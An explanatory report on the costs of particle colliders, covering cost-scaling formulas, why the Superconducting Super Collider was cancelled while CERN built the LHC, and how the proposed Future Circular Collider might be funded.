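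The highest affordable energy depends heavily on the assumed cost ceiling. Under a square-root law, that energy grows roughly as the square of the budget, so tripling the ceiling to $30 billion raises it to 80 or 90 TeV. Under Panofsky's linear law, tripling the budget only triples the energy. *Ultimate Colliders* adopts a limit of about $30 billion, or three LHCs, to explore the distant future, and a world budget of about $4 billion a year. Neither limit comes from asking a government what it would pay. In the same paper, Shiltsev also suggests that the chance of approval may fall as the second or third power of the cost above some acceptable level, by analogy with the prices of houses sold. If so, doubling the cost above that level would cut the chance to between a quarter and an eighth of its previous value, and there would be no sharp cutoff.

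A shortage of trained people may also limit how fast a project can spend money. The accelerator physicist Katsunobu Oide has a rule of thumb that one expert can sensibly spend about $1 million a year. A $10 billion machine built over ten years would therefore need about 1,000 experts, and Shiltsev counts no more than 1,200 to 1,500 in the world. The designers of the International Linear Collider expected to need an average of 1,600 trained people, including technicians, for eight years.

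### Why a square root rather than a straight line?

Raising a proton machine's energy from 10 to 40 TeV quadruples its cost under Panofsky's law and roughly doubles it under Shiltsev's formula. The results differ because Panofsky considered enlarging one design with the technology of the day, so that twice the energy takes twice as many identical magnets in a tunnel twice as long. Shiltsev fitted a curve to machines of different designs and dates, and he acknowledges that it seems to include the progress engineers made as the machines grew.

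A second reason is that every new laboratory has to pay for management, research, design and injectors, whatever its energy. Shiltsev compares this with power stations, whose total cost starts well above zero and rises gently with capacity. Suppose a machine of energy E costs a fixed sum F plus an amount c for each unit of energy. A 1 per cent rise in energy then raises the total cost by cE / (F + cE) per cent. If the fixed and variable parts are equal, that is half a per cent, the same as if cost rose with the square root of energy. As the energy grows, the fixed part matters less and the figure approaches 1 per cent, which is Panofsky's law.

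If fixed costs are the main reason for the square root, the formula will underestimate the cost of machines far beyond the 40 TeV designs at the top of Shiltsev's data. Some evidence from outside physics supports the square root. In one set of about 100 tunnels, cost rose roughly as the square root of length, and the price of power transformers follows a similar pattern. But in a set of 270 tunnels, the exponent ranged from 0.4 to 1, depending on the rock and the tunnel's purpose.

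Shiltsev meant his model for quick comparisons. In his 2019 prize lecture, *Electron Lenses, Tevatron and Selected Topics in Accelerators*, he describes it as useful for rough estimates during the American and European strategy discussions of 2013 to 2019.

### The Snowmass comparison

American particle physicists hold a long planning exercise called Snowmass every decade or so. For the one that ended in 2022, a task force under Thomas Roser of Brookhaven compared 24 proposed colliders. Some proposals included detailed costs, some included none, and some left out whole systems, such as the positron source. The proposals also used different accounting rules.

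Roser and colleagues replaced Shiltsev's three quantities with about 30, including kilometres of new tunnel, the length and field of each type of magnet, the voltage of the cavities and the number of refrigeration plants. They applied the same unit prices in every country and treated nearly all the machines as greenfield facilities. They added 25 per cent for research, design and commissioning, left out contingency and inflation during construction, and reported the results in 2021 dollars.

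Their model also includes the savings from mass production, which aircraft makers had noticed in the 1940s. The nth copy of a component costs the price of the first divided by n^b, where b is usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so doubling the order multiplies the total bill by only 1.5 to 1.7. Recent projects paid about $4 million per superconducting cavity module in orders of about 50, and $2 million in orders of about 100. The task force expected about $1 million in an order of 6,000. Part of the drop from $4 million to $2 million may reflect design, because modules that run continuously cost more than pulsed ones. Labour follows a similar pattern, growing as the three-quarter power of the value of the equipment.

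The task force checked the model against six recent accelerators, finished or under construction, and its estimates came within 20 per cent of the known costs. Only one of the six, the LHC, was a collider, and the test was not fully independent because the model's unit prices came partly from several of these machines.

The task force's cost estimates for the biggest machines are higher than those from the 2014 formula. For a 100 TeV proton collider, the formula gives about $30 billion in 2014 dollars, plus or minus $9 billion. Adjusting for inflation to 2021 and removing contingency and construction inflation brings that to about $24 billion. The task force's range on the same basis is $30 billion to $50 billion.

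Roser and colleagues also refitted the simple formula to about four dozen costs, many of them recent. The new version keeps the square roots of length and energy but replaces the power term with a multiplier for the rest of the machine. The Superconducting Super Collider would cost about $34 billion under the new version, in 2021 dollars with contingency and inflation included, compared with $25 billion under the older one. The same $10 billion ceiling, adjusted for inflation, would then pay for a collider of about 5 TeV instead of 7. However, the new version's estimates are about 45 per cent higher than those of the task force's own detailed model, so it may be too pessimistic.

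The detailed model also helps with the old dispute over strong and weak magnets. The cost of a superconducting magnet is proportional to its length and to the 0.8 power of its field. A stronger field needs proportionally less length for the same energy, so the total magnet cost falls only as the 0.2 power of the field, and doubling the field saves about 13 per cent. Most of the benefit of a stronger field comes from the shorter tunnel. But the rule for magnet cost describes prices that engineers hope to reach. Magnets of 11 or 12 tesla made from niobium–tin, the next alloy after the LHC's, cost about twice as much per kilometre as the rule gives, and magnets made from high-temperature superconductors would cost at least twice as much again. At those prices, stronger magnets raise the total magnet cost. At a fixed field, the magnet cost is proportional to energy, as Panofsky said.

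Cost differences between countries can matter as much as any of these refinements. Shiltsev (2015) noted in *Crystal Ball* that synchrotron light sources, accelerators built to produce X-rays, cost about a third as much in China as comparable ones elsewhere. A single set of unit prices does not reflect that advantage, which may not last.

In a more recent estimate, the part that produces the energy still accounts for less than half of the total cost. *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (2025) prices a 250 GeV linear collider at CERN at 9.3 billion Swiss francs in 2024 money. The collider itself accounts for 42 per cent of that, civil engineering for a quarter, and injectors, technical infrastructure and experiments for the rest. Halving the price of the collider's components would cut the total by only about a fifth.

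*HTS Potential and Needs for Future Accelerator Magnets* (2025) found that, across every collider built at CERN, the cost of the technical systems per unit of energy available to the colliding quarks or other elementary particles fell steadily as that energy rose. Most of the fall came from new technology rather than better manufacturing, which agrees with Panofsky's account of the earlier decades. If the trend continues, a machine that reaches 10 TeV on this measure should cost about €1 million per GeV, or €10 billion for the technical systems. To stay within that total, the magnets for a 100 TeV proton ring of 91 kilometres could cost no more than about €130,000 per metre, even if the rest of the technical systems were free. The LHC's dipoles, which produce half the field such a ring would need, cost about 67,000 francs per metre in 2000.

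In Symmetry's *Energy consumption, cost considerations could shape future of accelerator R&D*, Roser said that earlier research had focused mostly on performance, and that it was no longer clear whether society could afford the resulting machines. He was at least as worried about electricity, which he called critical to whether anyone would build another collider. The 100 TeV machine would draw about 560 MW, more than half of Panofsky's one-gigawatt limit for the whole world's laboratory.

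## Why was the Superconducting Super Collider cancelled while the Large Hadron Collider was built?

In the 1980s, American and European physicists planned proton colliders to follow the Tevatron. Congress cancelled the American one, the 40 TeV Superconducting Super Collider, in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion. Fourteen months later, CERN's member states approved the 14 TeV LHC. Both designs used niobium–titanium magnets, and both were intended to search for the Higgs boson, so differences in physics or technology explain little of why only one was built.

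### The machine in Texas

Physicists first discussed a collider with 20 TeV in each beam at workshops in 1978 and 1979. In 1983 CERN discovered the W and Z bosons, which Brookhaven had been building its ISABELLE collider to find. ISABELLE's superconducting magnets were also failing. According to *October 1993*, a short history from the American Physical Society, leaders of the field decided to drop ISABELLE and put the money towards a much bigger machine. President Reagan approved the Super Collider in January 1987. The Department of Energy received 43 site proposals and in November 1988 chose Ellis County, Texas, about 30 miles south of Dallas.

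*Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes a linear accelerator and three booster rings that would have fed a main ring. The largest booster, 10.8 kilometres round, would have raised protons to 2 TeV, twice the Tevatron's beam energy. The main ring would have been 87 kilometres round, with about 8,300 dipole magnets of 6.6 tesla and 1,700 quadrupoles. At that field, 20 TeV protons bend on a radius of about 10 kilometres, so each of the two beams would have needed some 63 kilometres of dipoles.

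The site had no tunnel, no injectors and no staff. The main contractor, Universities Research Association, a non-profit body of 79 research universities, had never run anything so large and had to set up its management and accounts while it built the machine. Tunnelling began in January 1993 and had covered 23 kilometres by the autumn. According to a 1994 chronology by a panel of government advisers, on RootsWeb's *Superconducting Super Collider (SSC)*, there were "no technical show-stoppers" when the project ended. Physicists wrote the chronology and had reason to defend their work, but the project's opponents in Congress seldom attacked the science either.

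### From $4 billion to $11 billion

Officials quoted the Super Collider's cost sometimes in constant dollars, which leave out future inflation, and sometimes in as-spent dollars, which include the inflation planners expect before they pay each bill. This makes the estimates hard to compare. A longer schedule raises an as-spent estimate even if the machine stays the same.

Most of the early figures below come from *Super Boondoggle* (Jeffreys, 1992), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute that urged Congress to end the project. The 1987 figure and the later ones come from *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee.

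| Date | Estimate | Dollars | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $3.9–4.2 billion | Constant 1986 | First full design |
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | As spent | Inflation up to completion in 1996; detectors |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | As spent | Congress provided money more slowly than planned |
| January 1990 | $7.2 billion | As spent | Redesign of magnets and injector |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | As spent | Department of Energy reviews; completion in 1999 |
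| May–June 1993 | More than $11 billion | As spent | Items left out in 1991; a further three-year delay |

Much of the early rise in the estimated cost came from inflation. The 1986 design cost about $5 billion in as-spent dollars, so the 1987 estimate was only slightly higher on the same basis. The 1991 estimate of $8.25 billion included $1.28 billion for future inflation, leaving about $7 billion in 1990 prices. Consumer prices rose about 19 per cent between 1986 and 1990, so the 1986 estimate equals $4.6 billion to $5 billion in 1990 prices. The real increase was therefore $2 billion to $2.3 billion.

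The 1991 figure included $760 million for detectors and their computers, which the 1986 figure seems to have left out. If so, the cost of the accelerator had risen by $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion. That fits Energy Secretary James Watkins's statement to Congress that design changes would add between $1 billion and $2 billion.

Those changes came from new calculations. Protons would have had to circle the main ring about ten million times at low energy while it filled, and simulations suggested that the original magnets left too little margin. Engineers widened the bore of the dipole magnets from 40 to 50 millimetres and raised the energy at which protons entered the ring from 1 to 2 TeV. According to the chronology, this was a more conservative design that many experts thought essential. Jeffreys calls it proof that the machine Congress had approved could not have worked as promised. The two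 descriptions are compatible, since physicists gave Congress a price before they had finished working out what the machine needed.

Soon after the $5.3 billion estimate, the Congressional Budget Office looked at what earlier accelerators had cost and warned that the estimate might be as much as 46 per cent too low. Adding 46 per cent gives $7.7 billion, close to the 1991 figure.

The rise after 1991 had different causes. Rezendes found that the $8.25 billion estimate left out about $1.2 billion of items that other budgets would cover, including $543 million for detectors, $400 million to run the injectors before the main ring was ready, and $185 million of land and infrastructure from Texas. The Department of Energy replied that it had always left such items out of accelerator estimates. Adding them made the estimate more complete without raising the machine's actual cost.

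Another $1.6 billion or more came from delay. The Clinton administration planned to spend $640 million on the project in fiscal year 1994 and about $550 million to $590 million in each of the next three years, well below what the 1999 completion date required. The department estimated that this slower funding would delay completion by three years and add about $2 billion, give or take 20 per cent. Delay adds to the total because staff and overheads cost money every year, however little is built, and prices keep rising on the remaining work. According to GAO, a year's delay would add about $400 million. The laboratory calculated that it could never finish on $550 million of federal money a year, because overheads and inflation would consume most of the budget after 2000. A department official replied that managers could reorganise the work to suit a smaller budget, but only up to a point.

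Mistakes explain less than headlines at the time suggested. The contractor had underestimated its own labour costs by about $200 million, and its contracts for developing the main magnets were $117 million above plan. The building contractor was running 51 per cent over budget. At that rate the overrun would have reached $630 million by the end, but the Department of Energy thought it was too early to trust the trend. Officials estimated that such increases would realistically total about $600 million, less than the $843 million set aside for surprises in the 1991 estimate.

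The estimated cost of the Super Collider rose by about $5.7 billion between 1987 and 1993. Slow funding accounts for about $2.2 billion of that, if the Department of Energy was right about the 1989 increase, and omitted items account for another $1.2 billion, which together make up about three-fifths of the rise. Most of the rest came from redesign, early underestimates and the resulting inflation.

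### The votes in Congress

Jeffreys quotes a Congressional Quarterly report that support in Congress for the Super Collider was nearly unanimous in 1987 and 1988, when 26 states still hoped to host it. Once the Department of Energy had chosen Texas, members from other states had less to gain. The House voted four times on whether to end the project.

| Vote in the House | To end the project | To keep it | Share for ending it |
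|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 165 | 251 | 40% |
| 1992 | 232 | 181 | 56% |
| 24 June 1993 | 280 | 150 | 65% |
| 19 October 1993 | 282 | 143 | 66% |

The Senate, which had always favored the collider more than the House did, saved the project in 1992 when the two chambers negotiated a common bill. That April, GAO had suggested in *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew. Howard Wolpe, a Michigan Democrat who opposed the project, complained that Congress only ever heard that it was "too soon to tell and too late to stop".

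In June 1993 the House adopted an amendment by Jim Slattery of Kansas that cut $400 million from the Superconducting Super Collider's funding and left the rest to pay for closing the project, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). Earlier that week the House had voted by a margin of one to keep funding the space station, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993).

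Supporters hoped to save the collider again, as they had in 1992. They kept its critics off the committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills, and the committee restored the full $640 million. This annoyed members who cared little about physics but disliked seeing a few colleagues overrule the House. On 19 October, the House refused by 264 votes to 159 to send the bill back without instructions, then adopted Slattery's motion to end the project, according to AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993). The Senate gave way and approved the revised bill by 89 votes to 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*, and the $640 million went towards closing out contracts.

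The opposition came from both parties. AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) lists 85 Democrats and 58 Republicans who voted for the collider in October, so roughly two-thirds of each party voted against it. Of the 143 supporters, 27 came from Texas.

### Testing the explanations

A few days after the final votes, AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) listed likely causes: rising cost, the budget deficit, missing foreign money, poor management, weak public understanding, the small number of jobs, party politics, new members of the House, and the supporters' tactics in committee. Some of these explain much more of the cancellation than others.

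Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who helped lead the opposition, told the House that the collider was "good science" but "not affordable science". Yet rising cost does not explain the House's 1992 vote to end the project. The official estimate was $8.25 billion, the same as when the House backed the project a year earlier. Critics had begun to quote $11 billion or more by then, and they could cite the Department of Energy's independent estimators, who had put the cost at $9.3 billion, or $11.8 billion with related spending. Even so, the largest swing against the collider came before GAO reported that the total would pass $11 billion.

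The deficit mattered in 1993. One new member told the House that a vote against the collider was "the way to send a message" about waste. But the saving was small. A supporters' fact sheet from that July, also on RootsWeb, put the collider at 0.6 per cent of federal research and development spending in fiscal year 1992.

In June 1993, the House voted on the space station and the collider in the same week. Almost exactly half of those voting wanted to end the station, up from 43 per cent in 1992, while the share against the collider rose from 56 to 65 per cent. Both projects therefore lost seven to nine points in a year, which is about what a general mood of austerity would produce, although the two station votes were on different kinds of bill. But the collider had started 13 points behind. AIP attributes this gap to jobs, since the station employed far more people in far more districts.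 A spokesman for the collider said it was big enough to be visible but not big enough for its jobs to protect it.

New members of the House get too much of the blame for the cancellation. AIP counted 113 of them voting in what it called the key vote, and 81, or 72 per cent, opposed the collider. If that was the October vote, returning members opposed it by 201 to 111, or 64 per cent. Had the newcomers voted in the same proportion as returning members, the collider would have gained about eight votes, too few to overturn its 139-vote defeat.

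The shortage of foreign money was a more serious problem. The 1991 plan counted on $1.7 billion from abroad, and by December 1992 about $15 million had arrived. In January 1993 the Department of Energy admitted that it could be confident of only $400 million by 1999. Japan was the only country likely to fill the gap. Japanese officials hesitated because they doubted that Congress would keep supporting the project, and members of Congress cited the lack of Japanese money as a reason to cancel it.

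Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Representative George Brown, who supported the collider, wrote in December 1993 that the Reagan and Bush administrations had settled the design and site as though the project were purely American and had asked for foreign money only later. The expected shortfall in foreign money was $1.3 billion, about an eighth of the total cost. Congress could have covered it if it had wanted the machine, but the shortfall gave doubters an easy argument.

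The contractor, Universities Research Association, kept poor accounts. It began work in January 1989 but did not produce its first monthly cost report from the required control system until December 1992. GAO found that its accounts showed a net saving of $2.1 million, when including known cost increases would have shown a deficit of $19.9 million. Representative John Dingell called the project one of the worst cases of contract mismanagement his committee had seen. According to Time magazine, investigators found spending on parties and liquor, and $56,000 on potted plants. O'Leary dismissed the contractor. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported the collider, thought these small scandals did disproportionate harm because they were the only part of the project his colleagues could understand.

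Historians also give weight to the end of the Cold War, which is missing from AIP's list. *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a comprehensive history of the project by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, describes a country that had expected to save money on defence but found itself in recession and austerity. A review in Nature summarised the book's conclusion as a "cold-war mindset" combined with the cost of going it alone.

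The Cold War seems to better explain why American physicists insisted on a national machine that would beat the Europeans than why Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider. The Soviet Union broke up between the House votes of 1991 and 1992, but the recession and the collider's other troubles fit the same dates. The collider was never a defence project, and GAO told Congress in *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (May 1993) that it expected no direct benefit to national security. The end of the Cold War also strained the budget of CERN, which still built the Large Hadron Collider. Germany, a CERN member, won a discount on its contribution after reunification and demanded a further cut in 1996.

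Physicists were also divided. Those in other fields thought the collider would take money from them, and the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson said that particle physics had almost nothing to offer the rest of science. But other areas of physics received no increase in funding after the cancellation.

### How CERN made the LHC affordable

The LHC would go into the 27-kilometre tunnel that LEP occupied and get its protons from CERN's older accelerators, whereas the Americans were building a new tunnel and new accelerators for the Super Collider. Because the tunnel's size was fixed, CERN's designers planned for stronger magnets than the Super Collider's, with a field of 8.65 tesla (later 8.3) rather than 6.6. They also put both beam pipes into a single magnet, while the Super Collider had two separate rings of magnets.

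In December 1993, two months after the American cancellation, CERN (1993) estimated the cost of the Large Hadron Collider at 2,230 million Swiss francs, about $1.5 billion. This European figure covered only materials, in 1993 prices. Still, it was only about two and a half times the laboratory's annual budget of 924 million francs. An outside committee led by the French physicist Robert Aymar endorsed the estimate for the magnets and their refrigeration, three-quarters of the total, and found enough possible savings to do without a contingency.

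The LHC had a lower collision energy than the Super Collider, but its higher planned luminosity partly made up for this. CERN planned for 10³⁴ per square centimetre per second, ten times the Super Collider's 10³³. By Shiltsev and Zimmermann's rough rule, the heaviest particles within the LHC's reach would be about 73 per cent as heavy as those within the Super Collider's, given the same running time. On Shiltsev's common accounting basis, the LHC cost about 40 per cent as much.

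European governments also argued about money. In June 1994 Germany and the United Kingdom withheld their approval because they wanted extra payments from France and Switzerland, which benefit from hosting the laboratory (Hansard 1994). A later answer in the British Parliament gave 10 per cent of the project's cost as the usual contribution from a host country. France and Switzerland agreed to pay about 200 million francs.

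CERN's member states approved the LHC by consensus at a Council meeting on 16 December 1994, but on severe financial terms. Their contributions would not rise with inflation from 1995 to 1997, and would then rise by 1 per cent a year while prices were expected to rise by 2 per cent (CERN 1994). In *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge*, Foà (1995), then CERN's research director, expected the staff to fall from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years.

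The Council also approved a machine that the member states could build without outside help. The first stage would leave out one dipole in three and run at 10 TeV from 2004. Adding the missing magnets by 2008 would raise the energy to 14 TeV. If other countries offered enough money by 1997, CERN could build the full machine in one stage. The American plan had instead included $1.7 billion of foreign money in its basic budget before anyone had promised it.

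By December 1996 Japan, India, Russia and Canada had agreed to contribute to the LHC, and the CERN Council had approved the text of an agreement for $530 million from the United States towards the accelerator and its two largest detectors (CERN, 1996). The American contribution alone was about 35 times what the Super Collider had received from all foreign governments by the end of 1992. The US Department of Energy had also reviewed the LHC and found, as quoted by CERN, that it had "experienced and technically knowledgeable management in place". Countries outside CERN eventually paid for about 10 per cent of the machine's materials, according to a CERN brochure, which is close to the share that the Super Collider failed to raise.

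### The LHC's own crises

Germany nearly upset the plan by demanding an 8.5 per cent cut in its contribution. Times Higher Education's *Collider slides off course* (1996) reported that CERN might lose the American money if the collider was delayed beyond 2005. The other members insisted that any cut should apply to everyone. The Council reduced all contributions by 7.5 per cent in 1997, and by 9.3 per cent from 2001, compared with the 1994 plan. At the same meeting it decided to build the full 14 TeV machine in one stage by 2005. To make both decisions possible, it let CERN spread its payments until 2008, and staff accepted a 2.5 per cent pay cut in return for extra leave.

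In September 2001, CERN's managers revealed that the LHC's costs had risen 850 million francs, or about a third, above the 2.6 billion they had to spend. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) lists 150 million for unplanned magnet prototypes, 180 million for more expensive magnet assembly, 150 million for outside contractors, 120 million for computing and 70 million for problems digging a detector cavern. CERN's director general, Luciano Maiani, said that only 480 million of the increase, an overrun of about 18 per cent, was for items in the original budget, because managers had expected CERN's general budget to absorb the rest.

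Council members were angry, partly because nobody had warned them. CERN blamed the budget's lack of a contingency, an omission that Aymar's committee had thought safe in 1993. The Council appointed an external review committee, also led by Aymar, as CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002) records. This time the advice included a contingency, detailed spending records and clearer responsibilities, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002). CERN cut back its other experiments and moved staff to the LHC.

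No member state proposed abandoning the LHC. Hermann Schunck, the German vice-president of the CERN Council and one of the sharpest critics of CERN's management, told Physics Today, "We are not in an SSC situation."

The LHC machine cost 4,980 million Swiss francs, including 3,756 million for materials and 1,224 million for staff, according to figures CERN published after the first run. CERN's share of the detectors and computing brought the total to 6,510 million. The materials cost 68 per cent more than the 1993 estimate, though the final figure includes inflation and some research, injector work and testing that the estimate may not have covered. Riordan and colleagues put the LHC's cost at nearly $10 billion, including labour and equipment donated by other countries.

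### Which differences mattered most?

Poor cost control cannot be the main difference between the two projects. The LHC's overrun in 2001 was a third, about the same proportion as the Super Collider's rise from $8.25 billion to $11 billion, and most of the Super Collider's increase came from delay and omitted items. Riordan and colleagues think management also mattered. Lyn Evans, a physicist with decades of experience, led the LHC throughout with a team that had worked together for years, while the physicists in Texas clashed with engineers from the defence industry. But a better team would not have changed the Super Collider's site, size or dependence on Congress.

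The LHC's great advantage was that CERN could pay for it almost entirely from its existing budget. The member states agreed to keep contributing, at a level slightly lower than before in real terms, and to let other research shrink. The Super Collider needed far more new money. Jeffreys expected its annual spending to reach $1.3 billion by 1996, about twice CERN's entire budget at the exchange rates of the time. A laboratory of CERN's size could not have built the Texas machine, even with patient governments behind it.

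Reusing an existing tunnel and injectors made the LHC affordable. The United States had a similar option at Fermilab, which already had a working accelerator complex and an experienced staff. In 1983 physicists had considered building a 4 to 5 TeV collider there for about $600 million. Riordan and colleagues argue that a 20 TeV collider, or a billion-dollar extension at Fermilab, would probably have escaped cancellation and found the Higgs boson years earlier.

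Riordan and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties with this argument. Nobody in 1983 knew that the Higgs boson would be as light as 125 GeV, and the 40 TeV design allowed for new physics at masses of up to 2 TeV. The government also could not give a project of more than $5 billion to one existing laboratory without letting other states compete, though it might have done so for an upgrade costing less than $1 billion. The Super Collider's size therefore helped push it to an empty site, which raised its cost further.

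CERN's way of making decisions mattered more once construction had begun. CERN is a treaty organization, and its members' science ministries settle disputes in its Council, usually by consensus. The LHC's overrun led to loans, cuts elsewhere and a later start. The Super Collider's opponents could try to end it in Congress's annual funding vote, and they succeeded on the third attempt. Energy Secretary Watkins seems to have understood this danger, and in January 1993 he recommended that Congress provide the whole remaining federal share, $5.5 billion, in a single year. That would have protected the project from both the annual vote and the cost of delay.

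The limit on yearly spending for the Super Collider is easier to identify than any fixed ceiling on its total cost. Reagan's government accepted the project at $5.3 billion, and the House voted to continue it in 1991 at $8.25 billion. For fiscal year 1994, Watkins needed about $1.2 billion to keep close to the schedule, but the Clinton administration requested $640 million.

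## What is planned after the LHC, and who would pay for it?

CERN shut down the LHC at the end of June 2026 for a four-year upgrade. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) gives 2030 as the restart date and 2041 as the last year of running. The upgrade will raise luminosity but leave the collision energy close to the present 13.6 TeV. New focusing magnets on either side of the detectors will squeeze the beams into a smaller spot. They will be the first magnets in a collider to use niobium–tin, which stays superconducting in stronger fields than the LHC's niobium–titanium.

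Mark Thomson, CERN's director-general since January 2026, said in Vienna that the upgraded LHC would perform six to seven times better, according to News.at. The upgrade will help most in studying rare processes at masses physicists can already reach. Under Shiltsev and Zimmermann's rule, collecting six or seven times as many collisions as before would raise the mass of the heaviest particle within reach by only 35 to 38 per cent.

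On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council unanimously adopted a new European Strategy for Particle Physics, in which European physicists rank their future projects. Work on the strategy began in March 2024 and drew on more than 260 written submissions (CERN, 2026). The strategy puts the LHC upgrade first and then recommends a new electron–positron ring, the first stage of the Future Circular Collider (FCC). The vote committed no money, and the Council plans to decide in 2028 whether to build the ring.

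### The first stage: electrons and positrons

The new tunnel would be 90.7 kilometres around and about 200 metres deep, under the border between France and Switzerland. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) lists four collision energies, ranging from 88 to 365 GeV, each chosen to produce particular particles: single Z bosons, pairs of W bosons, a Z together with a Higgs boson, and pairs of top quarks, the heaviest known particles. Over 15 years the collider should produce about 2.7 million Higgs bosons and 6 trillion Z bosons, compared with about 17 million Z bosons in all at LEP.

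The new ring's purpose is precise measurement. A particle too heavy for a collider to produce can still slightly alter the masses and decay rates of lighter ones. Physicists used this effect at LEP to estimate the top quark's mass before the Tevatron found it in 1995. The new ring could reveal heavier particles in the same indirect way, though there may be none to find.

The tunnel has to be long because of synchrotron radiation. At a collision energy of 365 GeV, each particle would lose about 10 GeV, or 5 per cent of its energy, on every lap. In LEP's smaller ring, it would lose more than 30 GeV. In 1983 Panofsky presented a formula for electron rings in which the cheapest radius grows as the square of the energy. Scaled up from LEP's 209 GeV, it gives a circumference of 81 kilometres, close to what CERN's designers have chosen.

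A five-year study by 1,500 experts found no technical barrier to building this machine. If the Council approves it, construction would start in the early 2030s. In June, Physics Today gave 2045 as the earliest date for data. In September, Thomson gave the second half of the 2040s. In October, *CERN* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, gave the late 2040s, drawing on his interview with the Financial Times.

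### The second stage: protons

A proton collider would later replace the electron machine in the same tunnel, as the LHC replaced LEP. With the LHC's magnets and layout, a 90.7-kilometre ring would reach about 48 TeV. Reaching 85 TeV with the same layout would take magnets of about 15 tesla, and 100 TeV would take about 17. The designers plan to fill more of the ring with dipole magnets, which lowers the field needed for 85 TeV to about 14 tesla. Published energies for the collider vary between 85 and 100 TeV mainly because nobody knows how strong the magnets will be.

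The most likely material for the magnets is niobium–tin. It is brittle, so manufacturers have to wind the coils before baking them at about 650 °C to form the superconductor. Individual short test dipoles at CERN and Fermilab have reached about 14.5 tesla, but the ring would need more than 4,000 full-length dipoles that run reliably for years with some margin below their limit. High-temperature superconductors could reach higher fields and work at temperatures that need less refrigeration, but they are still much more expensive.

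Proton beams of this energy also give off a troublesome amount of light. A proton in an 85 TeV collider would have six times the energy of one in the LHC at its design energy, so even in the larger ring it would lose roughly 400 times as much energy per lap. The light would release that energy as heat inside magnets kept only a few degrees above absolute zero, and removing the heat would take a great deal of electricity.

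John Womersley, a physicist who once ran the European Spallation Source in Sweden, wrote in 2024 that the proton stage could not start before the 2070s and would cost an additional 17 billion Swiss francs. The 17 billion estimate is probably out of date, because his figure for the first stage, 12 billion, came from an earlier phase of the design study and CERN has since raised it to 15.3 billion.

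If the proton collider reached 85 to 100 TeV in 2070, collision energy would have doubled about every 17 or 18 years since 2022. It doubled every 12 years between the Tevatron and the LHC's present energy, and about every three years before the Tevatron.

### The bill for the first stage

The 15.3 billion francs, about $19 billion, would pay for the tunnel and its infrastructure, the electron and positron accelerators and four detectors, according to AlphaGalileo's *CERN releases report on the feasibility of a possible Future Circular Collider*. That list does not include staff. If CERN has followed the usual European practice of counting labour separately, the total project cost under American accounting would be two to two and a half times as high, or $38 billion to $48 billion. Shiltsev estimated that the world could afford about $10 billion on that basis, with a more generous limit of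 $30 billion for the distant future.

CERN's annual budget is about 1.4 billion francs, according to a guide to answering the public's questions about the FCC (Gutleber, 2024, *Mise à jour de la discipline de langage 2024*). The FCC's first stage would therefore cost eleven years' budget, compared with about two and a half for the LHC as estimated in 1993. CERN says in a May 2026 brochure that it would spread the spending over about 12 years and take most of it from its regular budget.

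Thomson said in September that about 6 billion was missing. He hoped the European Union would provide half and private donors the other half. The franc and the euro are close enough in value to compare the amounts directly.

| Source | Amount needed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CERN's regular budget | About 9 billion | Available if members keep up their contributions |
| European Union | About 3 billion | €3 billion in a draft budget that governments have not agreed |
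| Private donors | About 3 billion | €860 million pledged |

Spread over 12 years, 9.3 billion francs is about 780 million a year, or 55 per cent of CERN's present budget. For much of that time CERN would also be running the LHC, which is due to stop in 2041. CERN made sacrifices to build the LHC too, shedding about 800 permanent staff, according to Canelli (2026) in *Europe’s Future Circular Collider could revolutionize particle physics*. Womersley thought CERN could need 20 years to build the first stage within its budget, even at the older estimate of 12 billion and with nearly half its funds going to the project. It would also have to borrow heavily to pay early bills.

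The private pledges are the first in CERN's history for a flagship machine. The donors include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel, and a fund set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt (CERN Courier's *Private donors pledge support for FCC* (2026)). €860 million would cover less than a third of what Thomson hopes to raise from private donors.

The European Commission's draft budget for 2028 to 2034 includes €3 billion for the collider, according to the Council's president, Fountas (2026), in *Regrouping for success*. The Commission lists the machine among 11 "moonshot" projects. The €3 billion is less than 0.2 per cent of the proposed €1.826 trillion total. In November 2026, *ЕС договори бюджет от 199,7 млрд. евро за 2027 г*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, reported that Austria, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Denmark considered that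 total too high. Governments were aiming for an agreement by the end of the year. When they look for cuts, a collider that would start construction only in the early 2030s will be easy to postpone.

Other sources are possible but uncertain. Karl Jakobs, the physicist who served as the Strategy's secretary, told Physics Today that many member states may be unable to pay more because they are increasing defence spending. Countries outside CERN could help, as they did with the LHC, and physicists hope for contributions from the United States, Japan and China. Womersley expected the American share to be modest, because the Department of Energy is already paying for a very large neutrino experiment. France and Switzerland, which pay 13.5 and 3.8 per cent of CERN's budget, may have to pay extra as hosts. The British government says hosts usually contribute 10 per cent of a project's cost, which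 here would be about 1.5 billion francs, a quarter of the gap.

### Germany's doubts

Germany pays 21 per cent of CERN's budget, more than any other country. In spring 2024 a representative of its research ministry told a meeting of German particle physicists that the project "has to be considered as not affordable" and that Germany could not provide the planned funding. Womersley heard that Germany had already made the point privately in the Council. He suggested that Germany objected partly because of its federal borrowing limits and partly because it feared that paying for a 90-kilometre tunnel would amount to a first payment on the proton stage.

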